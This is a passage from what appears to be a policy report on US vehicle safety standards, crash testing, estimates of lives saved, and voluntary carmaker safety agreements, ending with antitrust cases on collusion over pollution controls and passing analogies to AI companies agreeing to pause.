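Public irritation caused the early delays. For cars built between August 1973 and August 1975, manufacturers could avoid passive restraints by fitting an interlock that kept the engine from starting until front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress banned any standard that required or allowed it and gave itself a veto over future rules on passive restraints. Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist them, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. Adams cancelled the trial within months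 of taking office. NHTSA estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

By 1981 the car industry was in financial trouble, and the new Reagan administration reconsidered the standard, which let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA still thought that airbags worked, and it had expected them in 60 percent of new cars, with automatic belts in the rest. But the companies now planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, mostly of a type that owners could unhook and leave unhooked. NHTSA concluded that it could not count on even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use and that the benefits no longer justified a cost of about $1 billion.

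The car insurer State Farm and an association of other insurers sued. Insurers pay for injuries, so they had a financial interest in the rule. The carmakers' association defended the rescission. In June 1983 the Supreme Court held unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by dropping the requirement without considering a rule for airbags alone. By five votes to four it also found that the agency had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Justice White reasoned that inertia would favor the use of automatic belts, because a driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt that someone has reattached keeps working until someone unhooks it. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on this point, thought the agency had explained itself adequately.

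The Court required NHTSA to reconsider and to give proper reasons for whatever it decided, but did not order airbags. A later administration could therefore still withdraw a safety standard, but it would have to defend the withdrawal on the evidence. A company can leave a voluntary agreement without having to justify its decision in court.

The 1984 rule followed nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation, according to the Justice Department's *Geier v. American Honda*. It phased in passive restraints from September 1986 and let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. The rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable seat belt laws by 1989, so the carmakers lobbied for such laws. Not enough states met the conditions, but many passed belt laws anyway. Belt use rose from under 15 percent in 1983 to over 80 percent by 2007,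 which probably did more good than automatic belts. In 1991, after Chrysler had begun fitting driver airbags as standard, Congress ended the choice by requiring frontal airbags in new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

Airbags then killed some of the people they were meant to protect. Regulators had tested them with a dummy the size of an average man, sometimes without a seat belt, so the bags had to inflate hard enough to stop him. In minor crashes that force could kill a child or a small woman sitting close to the bag, and NHTSA has attributed more than 290 deaths to it. In 2000 the agency added tests with dummies of children and a small woman, and gave manufacturers until 2006 to comply fully. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; HIII 5th Percentile Female Test Dummy; Incorporation by Reference* (2025) was still revising the chest jacket and spine box of the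 small-woman dummy.

### Making injury measurable

In 1972, Chrysler and other companies challenged the passive restraint rule. A federal appeals court upheld the rule's purpose but found that its test did not meet the requirement that standards use objective terms. The government had specified the crash dummy so loosely that two laboratories could have tested the same car and disagreed about whether it passed.

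Dummies for car testing were still new. The dummy maker Humanetics dates the first series to 1966. In 1971 General Motors made Hybrid I by combining features of that series with parts from another manufacturer. Hybrid II followed in 1973, with NHTSA's support, and became the first dummy in federal regulations. It gave repeatable results, but its neck and chest were poor imitations of human ones. General Motors developed Hybrid III later in the 1970s, building on work it had done under an NHTSA contract. Its engineers modelled the neck, chest and knees on data about human bodies and added sensors to measure neck load and chest compression.

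General Motors shared the design of its Hybrid III crash-test dummy with regulators and competitors, and NHTSA accepted the dummy for compliance tests in July 1986. Since 1997 it has been the only adult male dummy for the frontal test. General Motors' engineering drawings are part of the federal regulation, and eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, lists them by number. The company presumably benefited from a rule based on a dummy its engineers already knew well.

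A shared dummy design only helps if every copy behaves alike, so laboratories have to calibrate their dummies. NHTSA requires its contract laboratories to drop the head, bend the neck forwards and backwards, and strike the chest and thighs. For example, when the head of a Hybrid III falls about 38 centimetres onto a steel plate, the sensors inside must record a peak acceleration between 225 and 275 *g* (1 *g* is the acceleration due to gravity).

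A dummy produces readings, and someone still has to decide which readings mean injury. In the 1960s researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit dropped the heads of cadavers onto hard surfaces and recorded which skulls cracked. They found that a head could survive a high acceleration if it was brief enough. The head injury criterion (HIC), which NHTSA adopted in the early 1970s, turns this finding into a single number. It is the largest value, over any interval from *t*₁ to *t*₂ during the crash, of

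(*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*²·⁵,

where *A* is the average acceleration of the head over the interval, in *g*, and time is in seconds. Because of the exponent, doubling the time only doubles the score, but doubling the acceleration multiplies it by almost six.

A head that hits a hard dashboard at 22 miles per hour and stops in a hundredth of a second has an average acceleration of 100 *g* and a score of 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000, which was the legal limit for many years. If an airbag takes twice as long to stop the same head, the average acceleration is 50 *g* and the score falls to about 354. NHTSA's 2000 rule lowered the limit to 700, measured over no more than 15 thousandths of a second.

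A car that meets the limit can still be dangerous. Later analyses estimated that about one adult in six would suffer a life-threatening brain injury at a score of 1,000. HIC also doesn't account for rotation, which can damage the brain without cracking the skull. NHTSA used it anyway because it was good enough to show which of two designs was less dangerous, and companies could use it to improve their cars while the science developed.

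### From test scores to deaths

In 1994, NHTSA studied whether cars that scored well in its crash tests also protected drivers better on the road. It looked at head-on collisions between cars covered by its crash test programme in which at least one driver died. Because both drivers were in the same crash, differences in speed and road conditions mattered much less. After adjusting for the cars' weights and the drivers' ages, the study found that the driver of a car with good scores was 20 to 25 percent less likely to die than the driver of a similar-sized car with poor scores. The scores therefore reflected real differences in safety, although most of the risk depended on other factors.

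Later devices make such comparisons harder, because a car that does well in crash tests may also have newer airbags. In a 2026 study of its own tests, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) analysed people with and without seat belts separately. It included only vehicles with frontal airbags and, for later years, only those that also had side airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid.

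A barrier test also cannot show what happens when vehicles of different weights collide. In a head-on crash between a 3,000-pound car and a 6,000-pound truck, each travelling at 30 miles per hour, the car's speed changes by 40 miles per hour and the truck's by only 20. The truck's extra weight protects its occupants but puts the people in the car in more danger. Pedestrians have even less protection, because the American crash standards were written mainly for people inside vehicles. The market has not served pedestrians well either, since they do not buy the vehicles that hit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) linked a rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists to the growing number of sport utility vehicles. Pedestrians made up 18 percent of road deaths in 2024, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*.

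### How many lives

American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million miles driven in 1966 to an estimated 1.10 in 2025 (2025 figure from Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). Safer roads, better emergency medicine and less drunk driving account for part of the fall. The rate also jumped from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.38 in 2021, although cars certainly did not become that much more dangerous in those two years. The death rate is therefore a poor measure of what the standards achieved.

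NHTSA instead estimates the effect of each technology separately. Its statisticians compare the crash records of cars with and without a device to find the proportion, *e*, by which it cuts the risk of death. If *D* people died in cars despite having the device, then

*D* / (1 − *e*)

would have died without it, and the difference is the number of lives saved. Lap and shoulder belts, for instance, cut a car driver's risk of death by about 45 percent. If 550 belted drivers died, about 1,000 would have died unbelted, so the belts saved 450. The statisticians remove the technologies one at a time, from the newest to the oldest, to avoid counting the same person twice.

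NHTSA's earlier totals were 328,551 lives saved from 1960 to 2002 and 613,501 from 1960 to 2012 (NHTSA, 2015). Simons and colleagues put the number at more than 860,000 from 1968 to 2019, including 40,099 in 2019, when 36,355 people died on the roads. They estimate that the equipment cost just over $1 trillion over those 52 years and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from the value they place on avoided death and disability.

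Simons and colleagues attribute 552,174 of the about 860,000 lives saved, or 64 percent, to federal standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers installed voluntarily. NHTSA's press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, credited the standards with all 860,000.

Even the 64 percent depends on a doubtful assumption. Simons and colleagues assume that, without a rule, the share of new cars with a device would never have grown beyond its level just before NHTSA proposed to require it. If 30 percent of cars had a device at that point and all of them have it two years later, the standard gets credit for the other 70 percent permanently. Electronic stability control, for example, was one of the devices that saved the most lives. The share of new light trucks that had it rose from 16.8 percent in 2004 to 49.4 percent in 2007, and NHTSA proposed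 its rule in September 2006. Voluntary installation was growing quickly and is very unlikely to have stopped there. The method could also be biased in the other direction, because some companies probably installed equipment early in expectation of a rule, and anything they installed before the proposal counts as voluntary.

The total is also an estimate. NHTSA has admitted that no database could supply an exact count, according to Christopher Jensen's FairWarning article about a rival estimate by the epidemiologist Leon Robertson. Much of the benefit from seat belts came after states began requiring people to wear them, but NHTSA's total credits the lives saved to the belts.

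## Crash ratings and voluntary agreements among carmakers

Equipment that carmakers installed without a federal standard accounted for more than a third of the lives saved in NHTSA's estimate. Some companies wanted to attract buyers who would pay for safety. Outside organisations also published ratings that embarrassed the makers of less safe cars, and several times nearly every carmaker in the American market agreed to adopt a common safety measure.

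### Who rates cars, and why

NHTSA began the first ratings programme in 1978. It crashed cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 mph faster than the legal test of the time, and published the results, later as one to five stars. In 1995 the IIHS, a nonprofit founded by insurers in 1959, started its own programme, which grades each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Carmakers can legally sell cars with a poor grade. Harkey (2025), the president of the IIHS, told Congress that the institute has no regulatory authority but has considerable influence over buyers and manufacturers. Carmakers use its award for the best cars, Top Safety Pick, in their advertising.

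Insurers pay for the IIHS because they also pay for injuries. An insurer that ran its own crash tests would bear the whole cost while its competitors got the same fall in claims, so insurers split the bill. They paid about $600 million from 1999 to 2024, or roughly $23 million a year, which is tiny next to what car insurers pay out. Insurers also learn which features work. IIHS (2016) quoted its chairman, Jack Salzwedel of American Family Insurance, as saying that wide use of automatic brakes would help insurers measure the effect on their losses and decide whether to offer discounts.

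### How a new test changes cars

In the first IIHS test, the moderate overlap test, 40 percent of a car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Over the following decade, most cars came to earn a good grade. IIHS researchers then studied crashes that still killed or seriously injured people in those cars. In many, only the outer edge of the car's front had hit something. The strong rails that absorb a frontal crash run further in, so the object missed them and drove the wheel back towards the driver's feet. In 2012 the IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which only 25 percent of the car's width hits the barrier.

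In the first results, only three of 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars earned a good or acceptable grade, and the Audi A4 and Mercedes C-Class were among those that got a poor one. No law required carmakers to respond, but The Autopian's *A New Crash-Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts* describes how the test caught them off guard and forced them to redesign their vehicles, sometimes at considerable expense.

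Some companies strengthened only the driver's side, because the IIHS tested only that side. When it tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, only one did well. The carmakers had plainly designed for the test, though the difference is partly defensible because a passenger has no steering wheel or pedals in front of them and more room before the dashboard. The IIHS began rating the passenger side in 2017, and companies then strengthened that side too. On the Wrangler, Jeep added a large bracket behind the front wheel, which off-road drivers dislike because it reduces ground clearance.

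The IIHS keeps its ratings useful by replacing tests that nearly every car passes. In 2022 it dropped its roof-strength test and added a small dummy in the back seat to its moderate overlap test. Front seat belts had long tightened at the start of a crash and then loosened slightly to protect the chest, but many rear belts did neither. The Toyota RAV4 and Honda CR-V, which usually score well, got marginal and poor grades in the new version.

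Ratings can lead manufacturers to exceed what regulations require. Harkey told Congress that in 2015 only 1 percent of new truck trailers met the institute's criteria for guards that stop a car from sliding underneath. By 2025 more than two-thirds did, although the federal standard was weaker and exempted many trailers.

But ratings rarely get a safety feature into every vehicle. NHTSA noted in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that only about 70 percent of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view cameras while its ratings were encouraging them. It was also unsure whether ratings would work as quickly for brakes that protect pedestrians rather than buyers. The IIHS began rating pedestrian detection in 2019, and most current braking systems have it, so ratings can also help protect people outside the vehicle.

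### The IIHS estimate of lives saved

Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated that better performance on five IIHS tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. All three work for the IIHS, and Nolan is its chief operating officer, so the institute was evaluating its own programme.

They first compared the number of deaths per registered vehicle in cars rated good with the number in cars that had any lower grade. The effectiveness of a good grade, *E*, is the proportion by which the death rate was lower. Then they calculated how many more people would have died each year if the share of cars rated good had stayed at its starting level, *G*₀, instead of rising to *G*. If *F* people actually died, the number of lives saved is

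*F* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) / (1 − *E* × *G*).

Suppose that 1,000 people died in side crashes in a year when the share of cars rated good had risen from 20 to 90 percent, and that a good rating cuts the death rate by 47 percent. As in NHTSA's formula, dividing 1,000 by 1 − 0.47 × 0.9 gives the deaths there would have been if no cars were rated good, about 1,733. Multiplying that by 0.47 × 0.7 gives an estimate of the deaths that the additional good cars prevented, about 570.

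Schumacher and colleagues separated belted from unbelted people because those in cars with lower grades wore belts less often.

| Test | Introduced | Lives saved | Reduction in death rate, belted | Reduction in death rate, unbelted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap front | 1995 | 24,920 | 19% | 44% |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 | 47% | 58% |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 | 19% | 36% |
| Small overlap front, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 | 20% | 25% |
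| Small overlap front, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 | 3% | 16% |

Schumacher and colleagues attribute the whole difference in death rates to better design in their estimate. They did not adjust for the driver's age and sex or the vehicle's weight, although earlier IIHS studies had. They consider their results close enough to the earlier ones, but the small overlap results give some reason to doubt this. An earlier study found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of cars rated poor. The new study found a difference of 20 to 25 percent, which should have been smaller than the earlier one because it compares good cars with a mixture of acceptable, marginal and poor ones. For the moderate overlap test, which accounts for half of the estimated lives saved, the most comparable earlier estimate had a margin of error wide enough to include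 no effect.

Like NHTSA's estimate, this one assumes that progress would otherwise have stopped, though government ratings and federal standards were also pushing companies to improve. Schumacher and colleagues respond that the government had been rating frontal crashes for 17 years when the IIHS began, so its influence on car design had probably already taken effect. When the government added a test that simulates hitting a pole sideways, for the 2012 model year, about 90 percent of the vehicles the IIHS had rated already had good side-crash ratings. A car that only just met the new federal roof standard would have earned only a marginal rating from the IIHS. This is a reasonable case for giving the IIHS much of the credit, but not all of it. Except for the first few years of government ratings, NHTSA's statisticians gave neither ratings programme a separate total, because they had already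 counted many of the same improvements under particular technologies. Adding the 48,352 to NHTSA's 860,000 would therefore count some of the same benefits twice.

Some choices probably made the estimate too low. Restricting the recent years to vehicles with side airbags and stability control hid some of the IIHS's influence, because the institute had encouraged carmakers to fit both. Schumacher and colleagues also left out unrated vehicles and people whose belt use was unknown. Before the researchers separated belted from unbelted people, the total ranged only from about 50,000 to 55,000 under different rules for which vehicles to include.

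IIHS (2026) valued the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times what insurers had contributed. The comparison overstates the programme's return because it omits what carmakers spent on stronger structures and passed on to buyers, but it does show how cheap the testing was.

### Volvo's seat belt patent

Without crash ratings or an industry agreement, Volvo once shared a safety design with other carmakers. In 1958 it hired Nils Bohlin, who had designed ejection seats for the aircraft maker Saab. He designed a seat belt that crosses the chest and lap and fastens with a single buckle beside the hip. Volvo began fitting it in 1959, patented it, and let other carmakers use the design free of charge. The belt is now in almost every car in the world, and Volvo credits it with saving more than a million lives.

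Volvo's free licence did not lead rivals to adopt the belt quickly. American companies put shoulder belts in most cars only when federal standards were about to require them. The patent would have expired by about 1980 anyway. Volvo's decision shows that one company may give up revenue for safety, but Volvo did not need other companies to agree. In the agreements made four decades later, each company promised to act because the others made the same promise.

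### Side airbags, 2000

By the late 1990s carmakers were adding side airbags to protect the chest and head. Frontal airbags had already killed children, and a child asleep against the door might be a few centimetres from a side airbag when it inflated. NHTSA asked the industry to deal with the danger without waiting for a federal standard. A working group of carmakers, airbag suppliers and the IIHS, chaired by Adrian Lund of the IIHS, published test procedures in August 2000. A laboratory places a dummy of a small child or a small woman in a dangerous position, such as leaning against the airbag's cover, then inflates the airbag and compares the forces on the head, neck and chest with set limits.

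Carmakers told NHTSA which of their models met the procedures, and NHTSA passed this on to car buyers. Parents could check a particular car, but the listings did not give a compliance rate for the industry. When NHTSA tightened its side-impact standard in 2007, it relied on the voluntary procedures to address the risk to children. Side airbags did not go on to cause deaths like those from early frontal airbags. This may be partly because side airbags are smaller, so the record is encouraging but does not prove that the agreement worked. Companies also had an obvious reason to comply, because a side airbag that killed a child would have been a disaster for its maker.

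### Cars and larger vehicles, 2003

When a tall SUV hits a car, its frame can ride over the car's bumper and crumple zones and push into the cabin. Lowering the frame or adding a bar beneath it protects the people in the other vehicle. Work Truck's *Automakers to Redesign SUVs to Reduce Risks* gave the expected cost of these changes as at least $300 a vehicle. Because the changes add cost to protect people who did not buy the SUV, competition is likely to discourage them.

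NHTSA's head, Jeffrey Runge, prompted the initiative by publicly criticising SUVs and challenging carmakers to act. In February 2003 their trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, and the IIHS brought safety experts together in Washington. CBS News' *Automakers Launch SUV Crash Initiative* quotes the letter the two groups then sent Runge, which cited the side airbag procedures as a model. They reached a full agreement by December. Months earlier the industry had insisted that SUVs were as safe as cars, according to HeraldNet's *Automakers will make future SUVs less lethal*. Eron Shosteck, the association's spokesman, told HeraldNet that the commitment was "unprecedented" because carmakers on three continents were working in unison on safety for the first time.

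The companies agreed that each SUV and pickup would have its main crash-absorbing structure overlap at least half of the zone where a car's bumper sits, or would have a second structure lower down. They also agreed to protect people's heads better in side crashes, which in practice meant more side airbags. Half of their new vehicles had to meet the criteria by September 2007 and all of them by September 2009.

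The Auto Channel (2009) listed 16 participating carmakers, and The Detroit Bureau reported that all new cars and light trucks met the agreement. The reported compliance was on time, but each company certified its own vehicles.

Estimates of the benefit shrank as the studies improved. In 2006 the IIHS found that drivers of cars struck in the side by an SUV were nearly 50 percent less likely to die if the SUV already had the lower structure (Work Truck, *Design Changes Help Reduce Deaths in Vehicles Struck by SUVs, Pickups*, 2006). By 2009 the IIHS estimate for light trucks in general was 19 percent, in both side and frontal crashes. In those studies, the trucks that met the criteria may have differed from the others in many ways. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement* (Greenwell, 2012) compared trucks built just before and just after their makers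 certified them. The death rate among people in the cars they hit was 8 percent lower after certification, but a supplementary analysis could not show an improvement in significantly more than half of the models. The report concluded that the results were some evidence of fewer deaths but not enough for certainty (reproduced in FenderBender, *NHTSA report examines effectiveness of energy-absorbing structures*).

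So rival carmakers agreed to spend money on vehicles to protect people who were not their customers, and apparently did so. Like screening by synthetic DNA makers, this is a counterexample to the claim that rivals have never cooperated on safety. The sacrifice was modest, though, because competitors made it too, as they would under a federal standard. NHTSA could also have imposed one if the companies had refused.

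### Automatic brakes, 2016

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent crash, and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In September 2015, NHTSA and the IIHS challenged carmakers to fit it to all new vehicles, and ten agreed at once. By March 2016, 20 carmakers had agreed, representing more than 99 percent of the American market. Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, called a commitment of this size "unprecedented", the same word Shosteck had used for the previous commitment.

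The terms were specific:

- Virtually all vehicles of up to 8,500 pounds would have the brakes as standard equipment by September 2022, and those of up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. In practice, "virtually all" meant 95 percent.
- The brakes had to cut a vehicle's speed by at least 10 miles per hour in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 miles per hour in both.
- The vehicle also needed a system that warned the driver in time.

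Each company filed a letter of commitment and a yearly progress report in a public government docket. NHTSA and the IIHS published annual updates, and Consumer Reports helped monitor progress. The companies reported their own figures, but anyone could see who was behind. In the first update, NHTSA reported that Toyota had put the system in 56 percent of its 2017 vehicles, General Motors in 20 percent, Ford in 2 percent, and Porsche and Jaguar Land Rover in none. Mazda and some Volvo models had automatic brakes that did not count because they lacked the warning.

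About 90 percent of light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic brakes, and all 20 companies had met the target for lighter vehicles by the end of 2023. IIHS announced on 2 December 2026, in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, that Stellantis had completed the second stage by fitting the brakes to all its heavier vehicles. Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz and Nissan had already done so, and the other 15 companies sell no such vehicles in the United States. The 95 percent target covered each company's whole fleet, so a company could have met it while many of its heavier vehicles lacked the brakes.

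The pledge was clearly faster than regulation. In 2016 NHTSA thought it would save three years, because a federal requirement could not realistically take effect before 2025, and the requirement the agency later adopted gave companies until 2029. But carmakers also had other reasons to install automatic brakes. The IIHS was already rating the brakes and rewarding cars that had them, and the equipment was getting cheaper, so it is impossible to tell how many cars would have had it by 2022 without the pledge.

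IIHS research found that automatic emergency brakes cut rear-end crashes roughly in half. The pledge's weakness was its threshold, which companies could already meet when they signed. NHTSA pointed out in 2024 that the vast majority of crashes causing deaths, injuries or property damage happen above 25 miles per hour, the higher of the pledge's two test speeds. The pledge also did not cover pedestrians. In January 2016, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety and Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, had petitioned for a binding rule because they expected a voluntary standard to be weak. NHTSA denied their petition the following year.

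### The federal braking rule

Congress ordered a binding rule in the infrastructure law of 2021, and NHTSA issued Standard 127 in April 2024. It requires every new light vehicle to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must engage at up to 90 miles per hour when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year. The rule gave most companies until September 2029 to comply.

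The carmakers who had kept their pledge opposed the rule. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider, but NHTSA made only minor changes. In January 2025 the association asked a federal appeals court to overturn the standard. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) stressed that the companies supported the technology and had spent more than a billion dollars on it, but objected to the requirement to avoid all contact, which it called "practically impossible with available technology". By its account, only one vehicle in NHTSA's tests had met the stopping requirements. The association wanted the European approach, under which a system may also comply by making a crash less severe. Its president, John Bozzella, predicted that brakes set to avoid every collision would stop cars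 unexpectedly and cause rear-end crashes.

In 2024, NHTSA considered the technology ready. Many vehicles from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the target in its tests, even at speeds above those in its existing procedures. Consumer Reports, which had monitored the pledge, condemned the lawsuit.

The new Trump administration put the rule under review, and the court suspended the case in February 2025 at the government's request. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) found it still on hold in April 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (24 November 2026) reported that preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in poor light, which gives some support to the carmakers' complaint. Cathy Chase heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that includes insurers and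 consumer and medical organisations. She replied in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that about 90 percent of new cars already had some form of the brakes and that companies still had nearly three years to improve them. She also found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

NHTSA has proposed the extension but not adopted it. The proposal would move the deadline to September 2031 for large carmakers and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. The public has 60 days from publication to comment, and NHTSA is also asking whether the core requirements are practicable and how often the brakes engage when they should not. As of early December 2026, the standard remains law, and the deadline for most carmakers is still September 2029.

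## Agreements to hold back technology, and antitrust law

In 2016 carmakers promised to fit automatic brakes by a certain date. Competition authorities in the United States and Europe have accused carmakers of agreeing to fit pollution controls late or to make them no better than the law required. These are the closest precedents for rivals agreeing on the pace of a technology. The pollution cases also show why frontier AI companies would need legal advice before agreeing to slow down.

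### The smog case

Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* recounts how car exhaust came to be recognised in the 1950s as a major source of smog in Los Angeles. A driver who paid for a cleaner exhaust would still breathe everyone else's, so buyers had little reason to pay for pollution controls, and no company expected to profit from fitting them alone. The carmakers responded through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. From July 1955 its members shared their pollution-control patents under a cross-licence, which let each company use the others' inventions and should have helped the equipment spread.

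In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Time magazine described the clearest alleged delay, which involved a "blow-by" device General Motors had developed. The device took gas that leaked past the pistons and fed it back into the engine to burn. It cost the buyer $5 to $10, and all new cars had it from the 1963 model year. The government alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

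The government also alleged that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to control exhaust fumes on all 1966 models. California law required such controls once the state had approved two devices, and in 1964 the state approved four, all from firms outside the car industry. The carmakers then found that they could fit their own systems to 1966 models after all. If they had agreed to wait, the agreement failed as soon as outsiders could supply the technology. Finally, the government said the carmakers had used the cross-licence to limit what they paid outside inventors for patents.

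The companies denied all the charges. The federal government had encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" such work. Chrysler had a point, because some of the cooperation was real. A later court judgment lists well over a hundred technical reports that the companies prepared or exchanged in the late 1960s, on subjects from catalytic converters to ways of measuring exhaust. The companies could have used the same committees and patent pool to speed the technology up or to slow it down.

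### What the decree settled

No court decided whether the automakers had broken antitrust law. A grand jury investigated for 18 months before the suit and returned no indictment. After eight months of negotiation, the parties in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* agreed on a consent decree, a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved it in October 1969 without any admission of liability. Several states, counties and cities, along with the American Civil Liberties Union, had asked to join the case because they wanted a trial or an admission that they could use to claim treble damages (three times their loss). The judge refused because the companies would not have settled on those terms, but he ordered the Justice Department to keep the grand jury's evidence so that claimants with good cause could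 obtain it.

The government's suit therefore left open the main questions of whether the companies had agreed to delay the blow-by device and whether any of them would have acted sooner alone. In *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), fifteen states asked the Supreme Court to hear their own case, but in 1972 the Court sent them to the lower courts.

The decree imposed no fine. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarises what it prohibited: sharing confidential information on emission controls, and conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the decree lapse, but the judge withdrew his approval because the parties had not followed the required procedure. The court's *Modified Final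 Judgment* (1982) replaced it for five more years. Under the new terms:

- The companies could not agree to delay installing pollution controls, or otherwise restrain each other's decisions on installation dates.
- They could do joint research, if it was otherwise lawful.
- They could make joint statements to regulators, but could not agree to withhold their individual ones.
- They had to license the patents in the 1955 pool to anyone who asked, free of charge.
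- They had to let the Justice Department inspect records and interview staff.

The judgment allowed rivals to invent a safety device together but required each to decide alone when to use it. The braking pledge fits that rule better than it may seem, because it set a deadline and left any company free to act sooner. The carmakers of the 1960s, by contrast, were accused of agreeing not to act before a certain date.

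### Diesel exhaust in Europe

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ruled that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust. This case is clearer than one that rests on untested allegations, because all of the companies acknowledged taking part. The collusion ran from 2009 to 2014, according to Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech*.

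Selective catalytic reduction removes nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, from diesel exhaust. The car injects a urea solution called AdBlue, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides over a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Up to a point, more AdBlue means cleaner exhaust, but it also means more frequent refills, which drivers dislike. At regular technical meetings, the carmakers agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and reached a common understanding of average AdBlue consumption. If a 16-litre tank has to last 16,000 kilometres, for example, the car can use no more than one litre per 1,000 kilometres, even if a larger dose would clean the exhaust better.

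The companies could meet the legal limits under this arrangement, but they broke the law by agreeing not to compete on cutting emissions further. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's competition chief, said they had the technology to cut emissions "beyond what was legally required" (DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021)). The case was separate from Volkswagen's use of illegal software to cheat emission tests.

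The Commission fined the Volkswagen group €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reports. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Kramer Levin notes that the Commission also cut the fines by 20 percent because it had never before treated an agreement solely to limit technical development as a cartel.

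The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including standardising the AdBlue filler neck, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and jointly developing a software platform to control the dose. When it opened the formal investigation in 2018, it had also considered their joint work on crash tests and crash dummies but found insufficient reason to pursue it. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* concludes that competitors may cooperate to meet environmental goals but may not use those goals as cover for a cartel.

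Rivals have agreed to slow down before. German carmakers together held back exhaust-cleaning technology for about five years, with no law requiring it and no outside inspector. They did it to save themselves trouble, and it harmed people who breathed the exhaust. Competitors could buy one another's cars and measure the tanks, and few customers would have switched brands for slightly cleaner fumes, so no company had much to gain by breaking the agreement. In contrast, a company that secretly kept training a better AI model while its rivals paused could gain a great deal.

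### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover almost any contract, so US courts sort agreements into two main groups. They treat a few kinds, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves (*per se*). The plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and harmed them, and the defendants may not argue that it had benefits.

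Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can answer that the agreement also helps competition, for example by creating a product that none of them could offer alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less restraint. EU law similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object" from those that do so "by effect", and the Commission put the diesel agreement in the first category.

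An agreement made with good intentions can still be illegal under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. A safety argument can help a defendant only if the agreement makes the market work better, for instance by giving buyers information they could not get for themselves.

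Even an agreement to pollute less can prompt an antitrust investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on emission limits stricter than those the Trump administration planned. The Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation, which it closed in early 2020 without bringing a case.

### Protection for joint research and standards

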